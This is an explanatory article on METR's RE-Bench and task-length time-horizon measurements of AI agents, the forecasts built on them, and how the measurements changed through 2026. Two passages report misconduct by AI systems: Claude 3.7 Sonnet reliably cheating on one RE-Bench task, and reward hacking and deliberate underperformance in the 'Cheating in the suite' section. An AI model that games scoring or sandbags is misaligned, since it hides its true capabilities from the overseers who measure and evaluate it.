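No expert worked on a task for longer than eight hours. METR calculated scores for longer time budgets by best-of-k sampling, which means taking k separate attempts and keeping the highest score. For a 16-hour human score, it drew two experts' runs on the same task at random, kept the better score, and averaged over many such draws. It did the same for agents, but with shorter runs. A 64-hour budget could be eight expert runs of eight hours each, or 128 half-hour runs by an agent.

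Best-of-k helps anyone whose results vary a lot. If an agent finds a good solution in 5% of its attempts, 16 attempts have a 56% chance (1 − 0.95^16) of including at least one good solution, and 128 attempts almost certainly will. All the models METR first tested did much better with 16 fresh half-hour attempts than with one eight-hour run. Parikh's explanation is that agents write code within minutes but then often get stuck on the approach they started with.

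The method is less natural for people. The best-of-eight score may well underestimate what one expert could do in 64 hours, because it comes from eight people who each started from scratch, while a single expert would build on what they had learned on the first day.

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, collected the scores as they stood at the end of 2024:

| Who | Attempts | Total time | Score | Estimated cost |
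|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 1 × 8 hours | 8 hours | 0.66 | $1,500 |
| 90th-percentile expert | 1 × 8 hours | 8 hours | 1.22 | – |
| Best of eight experts | 8 × 8 hours | 64 hours | 1.27 | $10,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 128 × 30 minutes | 64 hours | 0.61 | $1,300 |
| o1-preview | 16 × 2 hours | 32 hours | 0.60 | $600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | 128 × 30 minutes | 64 hours | 0.39 | $1,500 |

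With 64 hours each, the experts scored 2.1 times as high as the best agent. With eight hours each, the agents were between about the 10th and the 40th percentile of the experts. With very little time, the agents were ahead, scoring between roughly 0 and 0.2 in their first half hour. Experts spent most of the first two hours understanding the problem, and by then the median expert had scored only 0.05, according to Binksmith and colleagues. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives 0.12. On these figures, the best agents had 1.7 to 4 times the median expert's score in a quarter of the time.

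So whether agents did better or worse than experts depended on the time budget, which a single score would not have shown. Research projects last weeks or months, so how scores rise with more time matters more than the score at any one budget. A forecaster would want to know at what budget humans overtake agents, and whether that budget is getting longer.

The curves also let us compare models in units of time. METR found that DeepSeek-V3 with 16 hours did about as well as o1 with one hour. That gap is easier to interpret than a difference in scores on a scale from a starting solution to a reference solution. METR later included the RE-Bench tasks in its time-horizon suite.

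METR made only a limited effort to improve the agents' performance and strongly expected better scaffolds to raise their scores, so the agents' curves are best read as lower bounds on what they could achieve. o1-preview did much better in one scaffold with two-hour attempts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) did better in another with half-hour attempts.

### From 0.6 to past the reference solution

The record barely moved at first, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring roughly 0.6 in early 2025, about the same as its predecessor. That spring METR reported that OpenAI's o4-mini, given 32 hours, had passed the 50th percentile of human performance, averaged over five tasks. o3, released alongside it, did worse than other models on RE-Bench but got the best result on METR's time-horizon chart. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* advised against reading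 much into this discrepancy because the sample was small. With five to seven tasks and a few runs on each, two measures of the same model can easily give conflicting results.

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the reference solution in November 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives Gemini 3 Pro's score as 1.13, though Google DeepMind later put it at 1.04. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 in February 2026. The best-of-eight human score from 2024 was also 1.27, but the two scores are averages over different tasks.

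In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), an agent gets 16 two-hour attempts, or 32 hours in total, at each of five tasks. The company leaves out the GPT-2 and Rust tasks because they need internet access. Lifland and Jurkovic also use five tasks, but they leave out the Scaling Law Experiment, because models often succeed at it by luck, and the restricted-architecture task, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. Only three tasks belong to both sets. The 0.61 from 2024 and the 1.27 from 2026 are therefore averages over different sets of tasks and can't be compared directly.

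Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on three of Google's five tasks. It gained on the other two, Optimise LLM Foundry and the Scaling Law Experiment, where its scores roughly doubled. Google DeepMind guards against lucky guesses on the Scaling Law Experiment by averaging all the attempts instead of taking the best, but much of the improvement still came from this task, which other users of the benchmark had dropped.

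Pass rates avoid some of these problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* uses METR's published logs to count how often single runs reached a pass mark on the seven tasks.

| Model | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

These figures do not use best-of-k, so they show that agents had become much more reliable within one attempt. GPT-5.3-Codex is newer than GPT-5 but passed less often. The jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 may look bigger than the underlying improvement, because a small gain can push many runs over a pass mark if they were already close to it. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate is 97%, so this measure can barely distinguish it from a better model.

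Beating the reference solution is a much weaker result than automating AI research. Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench as an early warning for models that could "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 but was still below the company's alert threshold. Epoch AI points out that the tasks are unusually clean, with good feedback and little parallel work, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

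### Fitting a curve to a score with a ceiling

The best score rose by a factor of 3.3, or 1.7 doublings, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) to Gemini 3.1 Pro. This range is so short that almost any smooth rising curve will fit the scores. METR's original task-length graph covers more than ten doublings.

The score can't double many more times either. Binksmith and colleagues put the highest average a person could reach in a week at 1.5 to 1.8, and the limit with unlimited time at around 2.0. Forecasters therefore used a logistic curve:

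S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

S is the score at date t, L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth, and m is the date at which the score reaches half the ceiling. The equation can also be written as ln(S/(L − S)) = k(t − m). If scores follow this curve, the left-hand side rises in a straight line over time. But the left-hand side includes L, so a forecaster has to know or assume the ceiling before checking how straight the line is.

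Lifland and Jurkovic used such a curve in April 2025, in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over much of AI research within a few years. In one of their two methods, they estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, then added the time needed to get from there to an AI that could do all of a leading company's coding. They fitted the curve to the record scores to date, with agents allowed 16 hours per task. For the ceiling they used a bell curve centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5 at no more than human cost, and estimated that this was about the level of the best human. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

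Jurkovic trusted the curve more than Lifland did. Jurkovic's 80% interval for the saturation date ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

Critics objected that the fit used few data points and an arbitrary ceiling. These problems are related, because the scores available in April 2025 were too low to show where the curve would level off. They were all well below 1.0, the curve's midpoint when the ceiling is 2.0. METR estimated a range for each task's ceiling, and the midpoints of those ranges average 1.67. At the same k, going from 0.6 to 1.5 takes 42% longer with a ceiling of 1.67 than with 2.0.

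The forecasters accepted that the ceiling was a guess, but replied that guessing was better than not fitting a curve. They had also found that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the saturation date by around half a year. That is a fair defence of the date, given how wide Lifland's interval was. A ceiling above METR's estimates is also defensible, because METR estimated what a person could do in a week, and an AI might do better.

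Another objection is that agents can check their score as they work. Parikh says best-of-k is fair on these tasks only because agents can do this, and that it's unclear how many other tasks allow it. Without a scoring program, a researcher with 128 half-finished ideas would have to work out which was best. Lifland and Jurkovic added several months to a later step of their forecast for AI to learn to work without such feedback. The objection therefore affects how long that step should be more than when scores would reach 1.5.

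In a survey of 421 people that Binksmith and colleagues ran from November 2024 to January 2025, the median forecast for the best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 was 1.1. The result was 1.13. The forecast was very good, but partly lucky. The result came from five tasks rather than seven, and Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. Some respondents also forecast scores above 1.82, the maximum that Epoch AI calculates for the benchmark.

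Ten forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did worse, with an estimate of 1.45 for the same date (*What will be the best normalized score achieved*, 2025). In the other direction, Lifland and Jurkovic mention a paper that forecast a score of 1 in 2027, and say it was probably too conservative. They were right, as the forecast was more than a year too late.

Their own curve was still on course in February 2026. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 2.0 that passes through 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.27 in February 2026 reaches 1.5 around August 2026. With a ceiling of 1.67, it reaches 1.5 in about November. The ceiling matters less than it did in 2025 because the scores are now much closer to 1.5. This is only a loose check, since Google's agents had 32 hours per task instead of 16 and worked on a different set of tasks.

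By then the forecasters had replaced the model that used the curve. A critic had shown that the model's saturation date for RE-Bench was hard to reconcile with the trend in time horizons, and the forecasters had agreed that perhaps RE-Bench should not have been included. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which took the old model's place in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before that point.

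## METR's task-length plot, 2019 to 2025

RE-Bench can only compare models of roughly the same generation, because weak models score nothing and strong ones approach a ceiling. METR's task-length plot covers six years of models on a single scale, the time that tasks take people. METR first published it in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newest model on it. The revised paper that Kwa and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference extends the plot to o3. METR moved to a larger task suite, TH1.1, in January 2026, so the original tasks and results are now called TH1.

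### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues took 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software atomic actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Make a fine-tuning script run faster |

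HCAST is METR's set of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Many benchmarks keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which makes the models look worse compared with people than they are. METR tried to make most HCAST tasks realistic instead of as hard as possible. Tasks that take around ten minutes resemble the easiest meaningful step of a real software project. Those that take around an hour start to resemble small standalone jobs that someone might pay for, such as writing a script to convert data from one format to another. A program scores every task.

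METR started with only HCAST and RE-Bench, but no model from before 2023 could do any of those tasks. To extend the plot back to 2019, it wrote the 66 SWAA questions, each of which takes a software developer seconds to answer. It wrote them all before seeing how any model did on them.

### Timing the experts

The HCAST times come from professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR paid them bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. METR used 286 successful attempts out of about 460 total.

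A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. On a logarithmic axis, the geometric mean of two times is halfway between them.

METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable successful attempt. They rated every RE-Bench task at eight hours, the time the experts had. To time the SWAA questions, METR's staff answered them in a web app that stopped the clock when they chose an answer.

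These lengths are rough estimates. The 76 timed HCAST tasks had 286 successes, so each length comes from fewer than four people on average. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes hard tasks look shorter, because a person who gave up after five hours would have needed more than five. The experts had also never seen the code or data before, which makes tasks look longer. METR thinks its lengths are, if anything, longer than the time a professional would need for similar work in their own job.

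### From runs to a horizon

Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every run as a success or a failure, with no partial credit. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of experts who worked for seven to nine hours.

Some tasks are closely related, such as making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 one. METR groups these into families and gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of nine therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

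METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. METR fits h and β to the model's record. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means success drops more sharply as tasks get longer.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, h was 59 minutes, and the curve passed through 80% at about 15 minutes. The odds of success were therefore 4 to 1 at 15 minutes and 1 to 1 at 59 minutes, where the chance of success was 50%. Going from 15 minutes to 59 is about two doublings, so the odds halve each time the task length doubles. This corresponds to a β of about 0.7, and the odds of success are approximately 59 divided by the task's length in minutes.

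| Task length | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 98 to 1 | 99% |
| 4 minutes | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

METR's raw results show a similar pattern. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the paper, METR reports that the models of the time succeeded almost every time on tasks that take humans under four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours. Across all the tasks, average success fell as tasks got longer, with a correlation of −0.91 between success rate and the logarithm of human completion time. Length is therefore a good guide to how difficult a task in this suite is for models, though success rates jump visibly where the SWAA questions end and HCAST begins.

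The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate, but estimates at the extremes are unreliable. Epoch AI notes that a naive reading puts the 99% horizon below one minute, which agrees with the first row of the table. METR doesn't report 99% horizons. To measure one properly, it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

### How to read a horizon

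The hour in a one-hour horizon is how long the task would take a person, not how long the AI can work alone. METR reports on its web page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. In the original paper, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an expert's time would have cost.

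An agent can also run for days without having a long horizon. Suppose it solves a thousand maths problems that would each take a person an hour. METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is one that is hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. One of the paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate, and warns that many people overstate how precise these measurements are, in a note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026).

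The figure also doesn't mean that a model will succeed at every shorter task. The tasks are nearly all software work with clear instructions, and their lengths are based on people new to the project. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, but someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task were a coin toss, a second attempt would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%. But because GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks, even unlimited attempts would not let it complete more than about two-thirds of them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On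 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models on the TH1.1 tasks. When a model attempted a task several times, the results were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates that METR's type of curve predicts, the figure would have been about 60%.

### The line from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each horizon against the date the developer announced the model, and fit a straight line by least squares. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, with a range of 2.8 to 4.4 across the interval. The two end points alone give a doubling time of 203 days, close to the fitted value, since going from GPT-2's 2 seconds to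 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes took 10.8 doublings in six years.

METR calculated the interval by bootstrapping. It drew random samples from its task families, then from the tasks in them, then from the runs on those tasks, and refitted everything each time. It did this 10,000 times and measured how much the doubling time varied. The interval therefore accounts for chance in which tasks and runs METR had, but not for any difference between those tasks and real work.

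Linear and hyperbolic curves fit these points much worse than the exponential. Comparing the simplest curve of each kind that passes through GPT-2 in early 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 shows why.

| Curve | Horizon in early 2022 | Horizon in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30 minutes | 49 minutes |
| Exponential | 84 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Hyperbolic | 4 seconds | 12 seconds |

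The models released before 2023 failed every task longer than a minute, and METR put GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, from around the start of 2024, at 6 to 9 minutes. The linear curve is much too high on both dates. The hyperbola stays near zero for too long because almost all its growth comes at the end. The exponential is the closest, but it is still two to three times too high in early 2024.

We would expect a miss in that direction if growth had sped up during 2024. Kwa and colleagues noticed that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the long-run trend line, but found the gap hard to distinguish from noise.

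The 80% horizons were only about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, but they doubled at almost exactly the same pace, every 213 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) converts this gap into a delay. If the best model now can do a task half the time, the best model 14 months (two doublings) later should be able to do it 80% of the time. The agreement between the two trends is weaker evidence of steadiness than it looks, because both come from the same fitted curves. It mainly shows that β didn't drift. If newer models' success had fallen off more gently with task length, the gap between their 50% and 80% horizons would have widened.

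Transcripts give some idea of why the horizons grew longer. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs from a November 2023 GPT-4 model and 32 from o1. GPT-4 failed by repeating an action that didn't work in 12 runs, and o1 did so in 2. o1 gave up early or submitted an answer without checking it in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. But o1 was failing at harder tasks, so the two sets of failures aren't directly comparable.

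### Is the straightness built in?

The logarithms in METR's method don't guarantee a straight line. METR estimates each model's h and β from that model's runs alone, as a METR (2026) note on its modelling assumptions explains, and uses release dates only when it draws the plot. Shuffling the dates among the models would leave every horizon unchanged, but the points would no longer fall along a line. Nguyen and Fithian propose different statistical models for estimating the horizons, but they call the exponential growth "entirely empirical" and don't challenge it.

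The small number of points is a more serious concern. The original line is fitted to eleven models: three from before 2023, two from 2023, and six from 2024 and early 2025. The three oldest cover well over half of the six years, and they strongly influence the slope because they are so far from the rest.

They are also the least certain. Since all three scored zero on HCAST and RE-Bench, their horizons depend on the 66 SWAA questions. Some of those are multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of being guessed correctly, and METR's formula has no term for guessing. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest models available and plotted them at the originals' release dates. GPT-2 couldn't take in enough text to work with METR's scaffold, so METR entered zeros for it on the longer tasks. Removing those zeros made almost no difference to the results.

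METR found a trend in recent models before it added the older ones, which counts in the line's favour. Its early work used nine models from 2023 and 2024, without SWAA questions. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, the models from 2023 onwards gave a doubling time of 191 days. Kwa and colleagues extended that line backwards, and it came close to the points for the older models. Over five years, the difference between doubling every 191 days and every 212 days is only about one doubling. Although the line was extended into the past, this is a fairly good test because it used new tasks and models that had played no part in the first fit.

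In its early work, METR found that using only models from 2024 shortened the estimated doubling time to about three months. It judged that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust, so it looked for older models.

### Messier tasks

Real work often has vague goals, poor feedback and other people involved. To see whether this matters, METR's staff and contractors rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as irreversible mistakes, novel situations and an environment that changes by itself. A task gets one point for each kind it has.

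Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra point of messiness went with a success rate roughly 8 percentage points lower. But messiness did not seem to slow progress, which was about equally fast on the messier and cleaner halves of the suite. On tasks under an hour, success rates in both halves rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023.

This is only partly reassuring, because even the messier half of the tasks is quite clean. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so the suite can't show trends on tasks that messy. They also say they picked the 16 factors partly because current models seemed to struggle with them, so the messiness penalty might be different for older or newer models.

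One small experiment suggests that messiness affects people and models differently. METR took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents and replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without that hint in the modified task, it searched more widely.

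### Other software tasks

METR also applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects. The horizons again grew roughly exponentially, but much faster. These are the horizons in minutes for the six models with results on both:

| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 | 1.2 |
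| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | 18 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 | 17 |
| o1 | 39 | 51 |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. The fitted doubling time was around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 104 days for METR's tasks over 2024.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the difference to the human times. SWE-bench Verified uses estimates, rather than measurements, of how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. METR converted its shortest category, "under 15 minutes", to 3.9 minutes. METR's own contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of those tasks, with a geometric mean of 33 minutes. Two tasks from the "1 to 4 hours" category took between two and three hours, within the estimated range.

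So the easy tasks took someone new to the code about eight times as long as their labels, while the labels on the hard tasks were about right. Weak models succeed mainly on the easy tasks, so the short labels lower their horizons but not those of strong models, which makes the line steeper. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only six tasks. It also shows a limit to METR's argument that the slope is more trustworthy than any single horizon, because an error that affects short tasks more than long ones changes the slope too.

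In a third check, METR ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and o1 on five real jobs from one of its own code repositories. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these as the staff who maintained the code. The models did about as well as expected from their horizons when METR measured the jobs' length by the contractors' times, and worse than expected when it used the maintainers' times. The models failed all 30 attempts at one job, adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes.

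This makes the choice of comparison very important. By these ratios, a job that takes a newcomer eight hours might take a maintainer between half an hour and an hour and a half. At seven months per doubling, a factor of 5 to 18 is worth 16 to 29 months of progress. An employer with experienced staff should therefore expect the plot's milestones to arrive later than the plot suggests, even if the slope is exactly right. (Five jobs are too few to say how much later.)

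### Extrapolating to a month

Kwa and colleagues extended the line to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as a person does.

Going from 59 minutes to 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings. At 212 days each, that is 4.3 years after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or mid-2029. The paper's central estimate is slightly later, in late 2029, which makes sense because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the line that the paper extends. The 80% interval runs from late 2028 to early 2031.

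METR got that interval by randomly varying the tasks, runs, choice of models, human times and several analysis settings. The tasks and runs contributed most of the spread. According to METR's announcement, the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward by about two and a half years and put half of the probability in 2027 and early 2028. METR had less confidence in this estimate because it rests on six models.

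A range of about two years is narrow for such a forecast, and Kwa and colleagues say that real forecasts will have larger errors. The interval assumes that the trend continues and that the tasks are a fair sample of software work, and most of their uncertainty was about those two assumptions. They also had a theoretical reason to expect the line to bend upward eventually. An AI that could do everything a human expert can, at any length, would have an infinite horizon. If anyone ever builds one, the horizon must reach infinity at a definite date, which is impossible on an exponential trend.

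METR could not have checked the forecast with the tasks it had. To measure a horizon, it needs tasks of about that length, including some that the model fails. The longest task in TH1 took a person about 30 hours, and a month of work is more than five times as long.

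## The faster doubling since 2024

By the end of 2025 METR had few tasks left that the best models failed. In January 2026 it moved from TH1, a suite of 170 tasks, to TH1.1, which has 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors and easy ways to cheat. It then re-tested 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1.

The recent trend came out steeper. These are the doubling times in days, with confidence intervals where METR gives them:

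| Models in the fit | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

The top row did not move partly because METR reused the TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, since testing those models again would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Both long-run fits therefore share the three points that most influence the slope. The TH1.1 points fit a straight line slightly less well than the TH1 points did.

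### How much of the change was re-measurement

In March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newest model, the estimated doubling time for models from 2023 onwards was 191 days. Adding models from the rest of 2025, tested on the same tasks, lowered it to 165 days, and switching to the new suite lowered it to 131. The rate therefore rose from 1.9 doublings per year to 2.2 and then 2.8, so about two-thirds of the apparent speed-up came from the change of suite and a third from newer models.

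Re-measurement lowered the old models and raised the recent ones:

| Model | TH1, minutes | TH1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones, which makes the slope steeper. Four-fifths of the difference comes from GPT-4's shorter horizon on the new tasks, and the rest comes from Claude Opus 4.5's longer one.

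METR also changed the software it runs its tests on, but this had little effect. On the new tasks, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 had almost the same horizons under both systems. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. In a later note on its modelling assumptions, METR calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis.

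Errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans seem to affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. Replacing some of the tasks had a larger effect on the doubling time since 2023, cutting it by 21%.

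### Running out of tasks

TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, though none takes longer than 30 hours. In one eight-hour task, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, the programmer has to write custom code for a graphics chip to improve trade-execution software while keeping all its functions. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

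The extra tasks narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5. Its upper end fell from 4.4 times the central estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. The improvement didn't last, because the next models were stronger. In February 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, nearly three times the 5.3 hours of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier.

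On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty used to prevent extreme values in a statistical fit. If such a penalty makes the fitted success curve too flat, a strong model's curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and its horizon looks too long. The correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon to about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and advises against taking the central figure literally.

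That interval runs from the previous model's central estimate to a value 3.6 doublings higher. That is almost eleven months of progress at 89 days per doubling, or nearly two years at 196 days. A forecaster can't tell from one measurement this imprecise which of the two lines the model is on.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At that point it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and warned readers not to treat its graph as a complete record of the best models.

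A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the odds of success were about equal to its horizon divided by the task's length. If the same rule holds for stronger models, one with a 16-hour horizon should pass 67% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon should pass 80%. If all 31 long tasks took eight hours, the stronger model would pass about four more of them. Luck in which tasks METR included could easily account for that difference. Repeating the runs helps less than one might expect, because a model usually gets the same result each time it attempts a given task.

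### Cheating in the suite

When the difference between two horizons depends on four tasks, even a little cheating can greatly affect the comparison. A model is reward hacking when it gets the score without doing the work the task was meant to require. METR runs each task six times and looks for reward hacks with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary.

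If a model appeared to have a 32-hour horizon but reviewers had missed cheating on four of the long tasks it passed, its true horizon would be about 16 hours by the same rough rule. An estimate could also be too low, because a capable model might deliberately underperform. METR says it has improved its automated monitors for both problems.

An error of this size would affect the slope much less. Over two years at 89 days per doubling, the horizon doubles 8.2 times. If one of those doublings came from missed cheating, or from overestimates of how long people need for the long tasks, the true doubling time would be 101 days. That is still about twice as fast as the 196-day trend since 2019. For the true doubling time to be 196 days, METR would have to have overstated recent models' horizons, relative to those of early 2024 models, by more than four doublings, a factor of over 20.

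### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's November 2026 update introduced TH2. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that TH2 adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. TH2 also adds more open-ended work, including tasks that need judgement. Models did much worse on this open-ended work.

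The horizon kept growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Both articles say the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to TH1.1's figure for models since 2023. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much faster than the long-run trend and a little faster than TH1.1's 131 days since 2023, but slower than its 89 days since 2024. So the update supports the faster trend but does not show a further speed-up.

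The result also allows a loose test of the lines METR published in January. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in late November 2025, each doubling time gives a different horizon for 20 November 2026:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | TH1.1, since 2019 | 19 hours |
| 131 days | TH1.1, since 2023 | 36 hours |
| 110 days | TH2 | 52 hours |
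| 89 days | TH1.1, since 2024 | 89 hours |

If a work week is 40 hours, the result is closest to the line since 2023. The long-run line gives half the measured horizon, and the line since 2024 gives twice the measured horizon. But the change of suite limits what we can conclude from this comparison. The previous change more than halved the horizon of one version of GPT-4. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon would have been half as long on the TH1.1 tasks, the long-run line would have been almost exactly right. METR's doubling time is better evidence because it is based on more than two models.

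Kinniment and colleagues also conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Part of the difficulty is cost. By one estimate from RE-Bench, eight hours of an expert's time cost $1,500. At that rate, a single attempt at a month-long task would cost about $31,000. It would also take at least a month, during which a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow by 21%.

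### One line, a break or a steady curve

The pace between successive models gives a clearer picture of when the slope changed than fits over different windows do. These figures use TH1.1 horizons, except for GPT-2:

| From | To | Horizon | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 222 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3.5 to 5 minutes | 828 |
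| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 5 to 60 minutes | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 60 to 320 minutes | 113 |

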